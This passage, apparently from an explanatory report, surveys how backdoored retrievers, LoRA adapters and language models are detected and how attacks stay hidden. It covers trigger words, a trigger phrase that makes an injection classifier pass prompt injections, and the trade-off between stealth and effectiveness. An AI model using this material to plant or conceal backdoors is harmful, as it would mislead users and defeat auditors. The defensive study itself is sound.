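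A detector that doesn't depend on examples of the attack would avoid this problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which also tested the first step of Microsoft's scanner, takes this approach to backdoors. It fine-tunes one model to match another's activations, then ranks groups of prompts by the difference that remains. In all eight backdoored models, the group containing the trigger stood out, with z-scores from 7 to 205. A score of 1.645 would have placed it in the top 5%.

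The detector also distinguished the trigger from similar prompts. One model's backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts expressing that obsession scored higher than prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter or that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise. These results cover backdoors, not edited facts, but an auditor could use the same ranking to search for edits by comparing groups of prompts about different subjects, as long as the edited subject was among them.

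### Looking for a backdoor in a retriever

A retriever produces a vector, not a next word, so there are no word probabilities to examine. Researchers have adapted several older methods, most of them from work on image and text classifiers, to examine question vectors or search results instead.

**Activation clustering** divides the vectors into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious, on the assumption that inputs with the trigger gather together. If six questions lie along a line at 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10, the two groups have centres at 2.5 and 9.5. A question's score is its distance from the larger group's centre minus its distance from the smaller group's centre. The question at 9 scores 6.5 − 0.5 = 6, and the one at 4 scores 1.5 − 5.5 = −4.

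The method doesn't need a trusted clean dataset, but it always finds two groups, even if nobody has tampered with anything. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, therefore ignores the smaller group if it makes up more than 35% of the examples.

**Spectral signatures** look for the direction in which the vectors differ most. If eᵢ is one question's vector, ē is the average of all the vectors and v is that direction, the score is

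sᵢ = ((eᵢ − ē) · v)²

Suppose five questions lie at −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4 along v, measured from the average. The first four score 1 and the last scores 16. This method examines the vectors that the weights produce, whereas the spectral audit of DisarmRAG examined the weights themselves.

**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, two well-known methods of this type, search for an addition to the input that changes the model's behaviour abnormally. In the version for retrievers, the program searches for an artificial word vector that moves questions a long way in the suspect retriever but not in a trusted copy:

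value = (1 − cosine in the suspect) − 0.5 × (1 − cosine in the trusted copy)

Each cosine compares a question's vector with and without the added word. A word that turns these vectors by 60 degrees in the suspect and 10 degrees in the trusted copy has a value of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a word that turns them by 60 degrees in both. The program then flags questions containing a word close to the one it found.

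**Perturbation tests** make small changes to a question and observe the effect:

- TopK instability inserts a common word, such as "please", and checks whether the search results change. If the results were passages A, B and C before and A, B and D after, two of the four different passages appear in both lists, so the instability is 0.5.
- RAP also inserts common words, but measures how far the question's vector moves.
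- STRIP joins half of the question to halves of other questions and measures how varied the retrieved passages are. If a trigger forces the same passage into every result, there will be little variety.

### Seven detectors on a thousand questions

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) compared adapted versions of all seven methods. They had fine-tuned retrievers to respond to the word "author". Questions containing that word retrieved unhelpful passages under an untargeted backdoor and an article about Pavia Cathedral under a targeted one. Both backdoors used documents already in the collection, so a content scanner would have had no planted text to find.

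The test used 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require several facts to answer. None of the questions had appeared in the retriever's training. Thirty contained the trigger word "author", and the detectors had to separate these from the rest. In each of 200 runs, the clustering, spectral and inversion methods were fitted to 128 random questions, without labels showing which contained the trigger, and then scored the other 872.

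The table shows how far each detector's AUROC was from 50%, the result of guessing. The highest possible value is 50.

| Detector | Untargeted backdoor | Targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| TopK instability | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Activation clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| STRIP | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| RAP | 11.4 | 6.3 |

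Xu and colleagues used the same adapted program for PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse, so the results for the two are not independent. These are also the only methods in the table that need a trusted copy of the retriever.

The top three values are very high, but they don't show the direction of the error. An AUROC of 96.5% and one of 3.5% both count as 46.5, although the second means that the detector ranked nearly all the ordinary questions as more suspicious than the triggered ones. TopK instability had this problem on the targeted backdoor, where its AUROC was 16%, much worse than guessing. The cathedral article kept its place whatever words the test added, so triggered questions were unusually stable. Flagging stable questions instead would have given an AUROC of 84%, but a defender would have to know what kind of backdoor to expect to make that choice.

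For clustering, the direction even varied between runs. Its AUROC on the targeted backdoor averaged 68%, but individual runs differed from 50% by an average of 35 points. That average would have been 18 points if every run had been above 50%, so some runs must have been below it. A defender with one suspect retriever and one sample of questions wouldn't know which direction applied.

The test also used very few triggered questions. All 200 runs drew on the same thirty, so the repeated runs measure how much a detector's performance varies with its sample, but not how well it would do on new questions or another trigger.

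The comparison also includes no scores for a clean retriever. Questions containing "author" tend to be about books and writers, and a normal retriever also gives similar questions similar vectors, so some of the separation might come from the subject of the questions rather than the backdoor. The test measures how well each method picks out triggered questions when a backdoor is present, but an auditor deciding whether to trust a downloaded retriever also needs to know how often the method raises false alarms on a clean one. Running the seven detectors on the original retriever with the same questions would help measure that rate.

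Xu and colleagues also found that further training can weaken most of these signals while the altered behaviour remains.

The methods will probably struggle more with retrievers altered for only a few questions. Clustering and spectral signatures need a group of inputs that the model treats alike, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that they can fail when the trigger differs from one input to the next. In CAREAttack, each of the hundred target questions is in effect its own trigger. A sample of a thousand ordinary questions might contain none of them, leaving a detector with no unusual vectors to find. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that trigger inversion is nearly hopeless against DisarmRAG, because the altered retriever responds to so few questions.

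### Detectors in code generation

Some programming assistants retrieve example code before writing their own. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied retrievers altered to link an ordinary word in a request, such as "file", to a marker in planted code with a security flaw. The detectors in this study looked for the planted code, so their results give little direct evidence of whether they could identify the altered retriever.

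Li and colleagues tested three detectors on their own attack, VenomRACG, and on two older ones, DeadCode and BadCode. Two of the detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, examined the vectors that the altered retriever gave to code snippets. The third, KillBadCode, scanned the snippets' content for tokens that rarely occur in normal code. To compare the attacks fairly, the researchers planted more snippets for the older two, until all three were about equally effective. The table shows recall, the share of planted snippets that each detector flagged, across three target words.

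| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeadCode | 61–95% | 2–15% | 69–100% |
| BadCode | 72–82% | 4–6% | 69–100% |
| VenomRACG | 55–75% | 0% | 55–70% |

Clustering was worse at finding VenomRACG for only two of the three words, although the researchers conclude that it was consistently worse. For "get", it flagged 75% of VenomRACG's snippets, compared with 61% for DeadCode and 72% for BadCode. The differences are also uncertain because VenomRACG's results seem to come from about twenty snippets per word, ten in each of two settings, so one snippet changes recall by five percentage points.

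Spectral signatures did best with the MuSiQue questions and worst here. One likely reason is the share of altered items. If a share p of the vectors has moved a distance δ in one direction, this adds

p (1 − p) δ²

to the variance in that direction. In the MuSiQue test, 3% of the questions contained the trigger, so the added variance was about 0.029 δ². Ten snippets among the roughly 22,000 in the code collection add only about 0.00045 δ², some 65 times less for the same distance. Ordinary differences between snippets would then determine the direction in which the vectors vary most, and the planted ones wouldn't stand out along it. The two tests also used different measures. The MuSiQue comparison ranked all the questions, whereas recall counts only items that passed an alarm threshold.

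Recall can also make a detector look better than it is, since a program that flagged every snippet would have 100% recall. KillBadCode flagged more than half of VenomRACG's snippets but never identified the marker that connected them to the backdoor. When Li and colleagues ran it on a clean collection, it flagged the same tokens. It had removed the planted snippets only because they happened to contain some of those tokens.

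## Can testing find a change that affects only a few questions?

In behavioural testing, the tester asks questions and checks what the system retrieves and answers, without needing access to its weights or activations. But most of the attacks described so far affect only a few questions, so a test can't detect them unless it includes one of those questions.

### How many questions a tester needs

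Let p be the share of questions that would expose the change. One random question misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding the change at least once, this probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Share of questions that expose the change | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
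|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The shares in the top two rows come from real data. Xu and colleagues trained retrievers to respond to the word "author", which they found in 3.0% of MuSiQue's questions and 0.8% of those in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If a backdoor's trigger is a word this common, a few hundred tests should include it. A change to one fact affects a much smaller share of questions. If customers ask a shop's assistant 100,000 questions a year and ten concern the altered fact, p is one in 10,000.

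By the same formula, a tester who runs 3,000 tests and finds nothing can be fairly confident that any change affects fewer than one question in 1,000. But 3,000 tests would miss a change affecting one question in 10,000 about 74% of the time.

The tester also has to recognise a wrong answer. If they notice only half of the errors, p is halved and the number of tests needed doubles. In practice, recognising a wrong answer may be harder than finding an affected question. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. At that rate, 18 random requests have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

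### Why average scores hide small changes

Suppose a system answers 750 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. After someone alters it, 30 right answers become wrong and 28 wrong ones become right. The score falls only from 75.0% to 74.8%, so few people would investigate, although 58 answers have changed.

Random variation makes matters worse if the tester draws new questions each time. A score of 75% on 1,000 random questions has a standard error of

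√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

An alteration that turns one answer in a thousand from right to wrong lowers the score by 0.1 points. Reducing the standard error to a third of that drop would take about 1.7 million questions, but a tester who can recognise a single altered answer needs about 3,000.

### Comparing answers one by one

Running the same questions through the suspect system and a trusted copy avoids both problems. Comparing the two sets of results shows exactly which answers changed, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answers in advance. In the benchmark example, the tester would have 58 answers to read.

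For a retriever, the computation is quick. At the laptop speeds mentioned earlier, MiniLM would embed 30,000 questions in about a minute and BGE-M3 in about 46 minutes. Interpreting the differences takes longer. If the suspect should be identical to the trusted copy, comparing hashes is faster, so testing with questions is most useful for a fine-tuned or compressed version, where some differences are harmless. If fine-tuning changed the top passage for 5% of the 30,000 questions, the tester would have to sort through 1,500 differences, of which perhaps three come from an attack.

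These changes can be sorted by how far the new top passage rose. Harmless fine-tuning probably swaps passages that were already close in rank, while DisarmRAG raised an instruction that an unaltered retriever would rank far below the relevant passages. Sorting this way would miss attacks that swap two closely ranked passages, such as the two return-policy passages in the shop example.

Language models are harder to compare because a hosted model's output can vary from one identical request to the next. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, handle this variation with a statistical test. Some providers return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities along with the answer. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x", requests one token of output and records these log probabilities. After ten requests to each version of the model, the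 program averages the values for each token and computes

S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|

If one token's average moves from −0.10 to −0.13 and another's from −2.40 to −2.31, then S, the average size of the changes, is (0.03 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.06. To check whether noise could explain this, the program repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and recomputes S. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.06 or more, the model has probably changed.

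The researchers tested the log-probability method on 290 modified copies of five models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUROC was 91.5%, compared with 87.8% for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for a method that compares sampled answers. The uncertainty ranges of the top two overlap, so the method's clearer advantage over the algebra questions is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. However, only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

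An arbitrary prompt works in this test because ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes the output for almost any input, but knowledge edits are designed to avoid such side effects. The 290 copies included fine-tuned, pruned and noisy models but no knowledge edits, so it isn't clear whether the prompt "x" would reveal one. Every method also had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. When the test detects a change, it can't distinguish an attack from a routine software update.

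### Questions on which the model is undecided

A tester can make small changes more visible by choosing prompts for which two answers are nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues call these border inputs. They rely on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an alteration raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities move from 50% each to 50.5% and 49.5%, and a tester would need tens of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, they move to 88% and 12%, which a few dozen samples would reveal. If one token had started with a lead of 2, the model would have chosen it almost every time at the lower temperature, before and after the change.

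The researchers find border inputs by sending each random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial models they tested. The method needs only the output tokens, and it detected changes about as well as tests based on log probabilities.

In their theory, a tie is an extremely sensitive detector of almost any random change to the weights. But an attacker's edit isn't random, and it would leave the tie in place if it moved both scores equally or moved neither. Near-ties on subjects worth protecting are therefore probably better test questions than random ones. For a retriever, the equivalent would be questions with a small margin between the top two passages.

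### Raising the chance of a hit

Testers can also concentrate on subjects that an attacker is likely to choose, such as medical doses, payments or legal deadlines. Suppose a change affects one question in 10,000, and all the affected questions are about product returns, which make up 2% of the total. The change then affects one in 200 questions about returns, so about 600 tests on that subject are as likely to find it as 30,000 tests across all subjects. If the attacker instead changed a fact about warranties, those 600 tests would not find it.

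How much it helps to paraphrase test questions depends on the attack. DisarmRAG's instruction appeared for more than 99% of reworded questions, so one wording per subject is nearly enough, and further tests are more useful on other subjects. Knowledge edits can be more sensitive to wording. In the study that classified facts as edited or unedited, between 12% and 87% of attempted edits failed with a reworded prompt, depending on the model, method and dataset. A tester looking for edits should therefore try several wordings of each fact.

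If the alteration might depend on a trigger word, the tester can insert candidate words into ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues used "author", "how" and the symbol "##" as triggers, and a list of common words would include the first two. One of their backdoors retrieved its chosen article for at least 99.9% of triggered questions. If the trigger is among the candidates, one question per candidate would almost always reveal a backdoor this reliable, so checking 10,000 common words would take about 10,000 searches with each of the two retrievers.

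A tester without a trusted copy can compare retrievers from different developers, which are unlikely to contain the same alteration. The gain is modest because unaltered retrievers also disagree often. On the SQuAD questions discussed earlier, BGE-M3 ranked the right passage first for 78% and MiniLM for 70%, so they must have disagreed on at least 8%. If two retrievers disagree on 20% of a company's logged questions, and that 20% includes all the affected questions, reviewing only the disagreements raises p fivefold.

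### Triggers that spread to similar words

A tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger if a backdoor also responds to similar phrases. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measured how far backdoors generalize in this way, using adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model. The adapters learned to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into a model's input. The poisoned adapters also learned to classify any injection as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. On ordinary test prompts, they were about as accurate as clean adapters.

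The table shows how often other openings made an injection pass as harmless. It covers one strongly poisoned adapter for Qwen and one for Llama 3.2 1B, both trained on the same data.

| Opening added to the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 27% |
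| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter responded mainly to "RFC", whatever the number after it. The Llama adapter responded to "per". Openings that began with "per" worked 90% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the rest. Even the meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 90% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits off "per" as its first token. The study offers no confirmed explanation for why the two models responded to different parts of the phrase, so a tester can't predict which part will matter.

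A second trigger was a longer phrase, made mostly of common English words, that claimed an administrator's permission. Its effect spread much less to other openings. In three poisoned Qwen adapters, close variants of the phrase worked 58% to 70% of the time, while no other type of opening worked more than 3% of the time.

### Probing an adapter

The study turned these findings into a detector. It places 21 different openings in front of known injections and records the share that the adapter passes with each opening, r₁ to r₂₁. It then computes two numbers:

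mean = (r₁ + … + r₂₁) / 21

gap = largest r − mean

For five openings with pass rates of 0%, 2%, 2%, 0% and 46%, the mean is 10% and the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 36 points. A large gap suggests a backdoor that responds to one narrow phrase, while a high mean suggests one that responds to many.

The study calibrated the detector on four clean and 30 poisoned adapters. It caught all 30 even when the openings didn't include the exact trigger, because they still included other RFC citations. With every RFC citation removed, the detector caught 25 using the gap and 26 using the mean. The adapters it missed all had weak backdoors that often failed for the attacker too. For the second trigger, removing every similar phrase made the gap useless, because the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9 to 3.1 points and a clean one had a gap of 2.9.

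The detector raised no false alarms on the four clean adapters, but this is weak evidence because the study set the thresholds just high enough to avoid alarms on those same four. Even a fresh test on four clean adapters with no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 53%. The threshold for the gap is also very small, at 2.5 points. The test set has 60 injections, so one wrong answer adds 1.7 points to an opening's pass rate and two add 3.3. A clean adapter will therefore usually raise an alarm if it passes two injections with the same opening. One clean adapter from the second trigger's experiment scored 3.1, which would have raised an alarm.

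The threshold did carry over to other models. It correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters for a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and one clean and three poisoned adapters for Llama.

Weight scanning did better on the original model and worse elsewhere. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model, using a statistic that measures how much the size of the weight change varies across an adapter's 196 altered matrices. The statistic also caught the adapters that probing without RFC citations missed. On the larger Qwen model, its AUROC fell to about 65%, and none of the 19 statistics tested exceeded 70%. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. On Llama, the original statistic failed, but four others separated three clean adapters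 from three poisoned ones.

The threshold for flagging an adapter by its weights also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold calibrated at rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all six adapters at rank 32, three of which were clean. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but would need a set of clean adapters for each model and rank to calibrate the threshold. Probing avoids most of this calibration but requires an opening that resembles the trigger.

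Testing for a false fact would be harder than these results suggest. The study's trigger worked on injections of any kind, so the same 60 prompts could test every opening. An adapter with one altered fact changes only the answers to questions about that fact, so the tester has to ask about it and know the right answer.

### Ordinary and triggered questions in agentic search

A company can keep testing after launch by logging what its system retrieves for real questions. If the attacker's target is worth attacking, users will eventually ask about it, although some may receive false answers before anyone notices.

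The logs contain more evidence in agentic search, where a language model searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested backdoored retrievers in such a system. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B searched Wikipedia and got three passages per round. The retriever received the user's original question along with each new query, so a trigger in the question remained active throughout the search.

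The table shows F1 scores for the retrievers with the trigger "author", on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, ordinary questions | Backdoored, triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

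Across all three triggers, the backdoor changed F1 on ordinary questions by at most 1.92 points, and that largest change was an improvement. On questions containing a trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The loss was about 26 points on TriviaQA with E5, so if 0.8% of users' questions contain the trigger "author", the overall average falls by only about 0.2 points, which is well within the range of changes seen on ordinary questions.

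Grouping logged questions by the words they contain would make the loss easier to see. On 90 questions that naturally contained "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever than with the original. The company would need a large log, since only about eight in 1,000 questions like TriviaQA's contain that word. It would also need a way to judge the answers, such as users' corrections or comparison with answers produced using a trusted retriever.

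### Documents that keep coming back

The targeted backdoor mentioned earlier promoted the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral. When the question contained the trigger, the article appeared in every round of at least 99.8% of searches. In one case, the system was asked for the name of the American president's helicopter and answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions, instead of "Marine One".

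The article also appeared in 1.8% to 2.7% of ordinary searches with the backdoored retrievers, and in none with the originals. The language model's own search queries may sometimes have contained "author", which could explain some of these appearances. By the sampling formula, a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have a 95% chance of seeing the article at least once after asking between 110 and 165 ordinary questions.

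A single search that returns an article about a cathedral wouldn't look suspicious, so the tester has to count how often each document appears and compare the counts with those from a trusted retriever. Over 1,000 questions, even the smallest leak makes the suspect retriever return the article in 18 searches, while the trusted one never returns it. If both retrievers were equally likely to return it, the chance that all 18 appearances would come from the suspect one is about one in 260,000. However, fine-tuning without a backdoor may also make a retriever return some documents more often, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often that happens after the same training. A large increase in a document's appearances is therefore a reason to look further, starting with whether the questions that retrieve it are related to its subject.

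The tester should compare the two retrievers on the same logged queries to isolate the retriever's effect. If the tester reran the whole search with the trusted retriever, different passages in the first round could lead the language model to write different queries in the second, and the two searches would soon have little in common.

This monitoring works best when an attack promotes one document for many questions. If an altered retriever swaps two passages for a single question, neither passage's count will change much. The comparison would show the swap only after someone asked that question, and the tester would still have to distinguish it from harmless differences.

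### Searches that run long

The cathedral backdoor also lengthened searches, although Xu and colleagues had trained other retrievers, not this one, to do that. With E5, the average search rose from 2.2 to 3.0 rounds on HotpotQA and from 1.6 to 2.5 on TriviaQA when the question contained the trigger. Longer searches cost more and take more time, so a company might notice higher bills or slower responses before it checked any answers.

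A single long search is weak evidence of an attack, because hard questions take many rounds even without an attack. In a separate test with an unaltered retriever and no practical limit on rounds, the average search took 2.1 rounds on HotpotQA and 1.5 on TriviaQA, but the longest took 20 and 14. A company's overall average is no better, because if 0.8% of questions contain the trigger and each takes 0.9 extra rounds, the average rises by less than 0.01. As with answer quality, the company would have to compare groups of questions that share a word or a subject.

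Monitoring search length also misses some errors. On two HotpotQA questions, the system took two search rounds both with and without the trigger, but only the triggered answers were wrong. A monitor could flag the triggered search on a question about the nickname "Georgia Peach". Without the trigger, the system named the baseball player Ty Cobb after two rounds, but with it, the system searched five times, reached its limit and gave no answer.

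## Does staying hidden cost the attacker effectiveness?

An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm may have to accept fewer targets or a weaker effect. A retriever altered for many questions is more likely to do badly on a benchmark than one altered for a single question, and a search that takes twice as long is easier to notice than one that takes slightly longer. How much the attacker gives up depends on the detector, and some detectors don't force them to give up anything.

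### The price of avoiding an alarm

Suppose a detector scores every system and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold τ. The trade-off between stealth and effectiveness is a curve:

best hidden success at τ = highest success rate of any attack that scores below τ

The effectiveness an attacker loses by hiding is the gap between this rate and the highest success rate possible without the detector. Suppose three versions of an attack succeed 94%, 80% and 50% of the time and score 9, 4 and 1 on the detector. With the threshold at 10, the attacker can use the best version and loses nothing. With the threshold at 5, the best remaining version succeeds 80% of the time, a loss of 14 percentage points. At 2, the loss is 44 points. Lowering the threshold never helps the attacker, but it usually gives the defender more false alarms.

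How much effectiveness an attacker loses by staying hidden depends on the detector and what it can access. DisarmRAG passed the perplexity and spectral checks at full strength, so evading them did not reduce its effectiveness. Comparing the retriever's hash with the original's would reveal any edit, so no attack that edits the retriever could succeed undetected against that check. The margin law for stored vectors gives results between these extremes. With BGE-M3, tightening the tolerance from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the exposed share of SQuAD questions from 75% to 25%.

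Experiments tend to overstate how much effectiveness an attacker loses by staying hidden, because the tested attack may not be the best one possible. For example, TrustRAG cut DisarmRAG's average success rate by about 66 points, but after Dai and colleagues made one tentative adaptation to the attack, the apparent loss was only about 17 points.

### More targets in one retriever

Dai and colleagues also measured the effect of making one altered retriever cover more target questions. The table shows the success rate with GPT-4o mini and the percentage points of recall lost on ordinary questions, with recall again measured over the first hundred results.

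| Targets | Natural Questions: success | Recall lost | HotpotQA: success | Recall lost | MS MARCO: success | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1.13 | 84% | 0.39 | 87% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.36 | 83% | 0.92 | 86% | 1.17 |
| 10 | 84% | 1.44 | 81% | 1.79 | 84% | 1.62 |
| 20 | 82% | 3.42 | 79% | 2.82 | 83% | 3.07 |
| 25 | 78% | 3.61 | 78% | 3.25 | 83% | 3.40 |

On Natural Questions, increasing the number of targets from 5 to 25 lowered the success rate from 90% to 78% and raised the recall loss from 1.36 to 3.61 points. On MS MARCO, the success rate hardly changed, but the recall loss nearly tripled.

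An attacker with a lower success rate can still achieve more overall. On Natural Questions, increasing a retriever's targets from one to 25 raises the number of answers the attacker controls from about one to 19 or 20, while the recall loss roughly triples. The larger attack therefore causes less recall loss per false answer and is better hidden by that measure.

Whether a tester would notice these losses depends on whether they have a trusted copy of the original system for comparison. If 1,000 test questions have one right passage each, a loss of 1.13 points means that at least 11 of those passages dropped out of the first hundred results. A tester who ran the same questions through a trusted copy would see each of them. But if the system were a fine-tuned variant with no exact original available, the tester would probably attribute a change of one to four points to the fine-tuning.

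The size of the measured drop in retrieval quality also depends on the measure used. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so it is sensitive to changes near the top of the results. With 25 targets, it fell by 5.2 points on HotpotQA, more than recall did, but by 1.7 points on Natural Questions, less than half the recall loss. A tester who tracks one measure on one dataset could easily pick the combination that shows the smallest drop.

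These curves describe DisarmRAG, and other methods may do better. CAREAttack put a hundred targets into one file with very little change in ordinary results, but its task is easier because it delivers false passages without an instruction.

### Clumsy attacks lose on both counts

Comparing different attacks can misleadingly suggest that staying hidden makes an attack more effective. Dai and colleagues trained one retriever directly to match target questions with the planted instruction. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on Natural Questions, but recall fell by 12.2 points there and by 20.5 points on HotpotQA. DisarmRAG succeeded 94% of the time and reduced recall by about one point. The cruder direct fine-tuning mentioned earlier reduced recall by 73.5 points, leaving a retriever that found only about 4% of the relevant passages and that nobody would keep using.

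The best-hidden of the three attacks was also effective. This isn't evidence against a trade-off, because the trade-off curve describes only the most effective attack at each threshold, and the other two attacks are far below it. It does mean that a detector that catches clumsy attacks may not make careful ones any less effective.

Some attacks improve the scores, as TrojanRAG did on Natural Questions. A simplified version of DisarmRAG's edit raised recall by 4.1 points on a collection of debating arguments. An alarm that responds only to falling scores would miss both gains. Legitimate fine-tuning can also raise scores, so an unexplained improvement is only a reason to investigate further.

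### Longer searches and worse answers

Xu and colleagues attacked agentic search by training retrievers to prolong searches when a question contained the trigger. They used three attack strengths and tested each on 1,000 questions per dataset. The table compares triggered questions with ordinary ones on the same altered retriever.

| Strength | HotpotQA: search rounds | Waiting time | F1 points | TriviaQA: search rounds | Waiting time | F1 points |
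|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +16% | +6% | −12.6 | +25% | +27% | −9.1 |
| Medium | +50% | +47% | −27.1 | +72% | +64% | −20.4 |
| High | +79% | +80% | −28.9 | +88% | +126% | −24.0 |

Raising the attack from medium to high strength added a lot of visible overhead but little damage. On HotpotQA, it raised the extra text the language model had to process from 35% to 81% but lowered F1 by only another 1.9 points. On TriviaQA, it nearly doubled the increase in waiting time and lowered F1 by another 3.6 points.

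Suppose a company compares groups of questions that share a word and raises an alarm when a group's searches run 60% longer than usual. On HotpotQA, this would rule out only the strongest attack setting, so an attacker who wanted wrong answers would do 1.9 points less damage. An alarm at 30% would leave only the weakest setting and cut the damage from 28.9 points to 12.6. Only three settings were tested, though, so an attacker might find a better one between them. The 30% alarm would also go off more often for groups of questions that are simply hard.

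This calculation assumes that the attacker wants wrong answers. If the attacker instead wants to run up the company's costs, as with this backdoor, the attack can't succeed without being visible, because the damage is extra computation that the company pays for. Even then, search length on ordinary questions stayed nearly the same at every strength.

Hiding from detectors that examine the retriever was much cheaper, because the further training mentioned earlier hardly reduced the damage to answers.

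### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These measurements all come from particular attacks on particular systems. Cryptographers have asked more generally whether an attacker could ever hide from every detector at once without losing any effectiveness.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a classifier as accurate as an honest one, but anyone with a secret key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. They prove two main results about what the bank can find out, both for efficient testers, meaning those whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

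| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption | What no efficient tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original |
| All weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random weights in it | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard | Tell the altered model from an honestly trained one |

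*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the guarantee against a tester who has the weights is strictly stronger, because such a tester can also run every check that only requires asking the system questions. Most cryptographers believe the assumptions, and much of today's encryption depends on similar ones. If they hold, the attacker gives up no effectiveness to stay hidden from any efficient detector with the stated access, including detectors not yet invented.

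The stronger result covers models much simpler than a language model or a retriever. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says the proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, so that a tester knows exactly what untampered weights should look like. The weights of a trained language model don't follow a known distribution. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether the result extends to models in general.

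Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the theory to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code doesn't reveal how it works. That technique is still impractical. Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformers, the usual architecture of language models. No efficient tester can set off these backdoors, even with access to the weights, but a tester might still be able to see from the weights that something is there. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of undetectability that doesn't depend on limits to the tester's computing power.

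### Attacks on ordinary questions are different

The loan backdoor works only on inputs that someone has changed with the key. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such inputs must almost never occur in ordinary data, or accuracy tests would expose the backdoor. This suits a fraudster who fills in the application personally, but not an attacker who wants a shop's customers to hear the wrong return period, because the customers have no key and ask their questions in plain words. That attacker has to change the answers to ordinary questions, so a tester who asks the same questions will also get the wrong answers.

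Attacks of this kind must give up some reach to stay hidden because, by the sampling formula given earlier, random checks find an attack sooner the more questions it affects. Wide attacks are therefore much easier to detect, but an attacker interested in one obscure fact can stay hidden with almost no loss of effectiveness.

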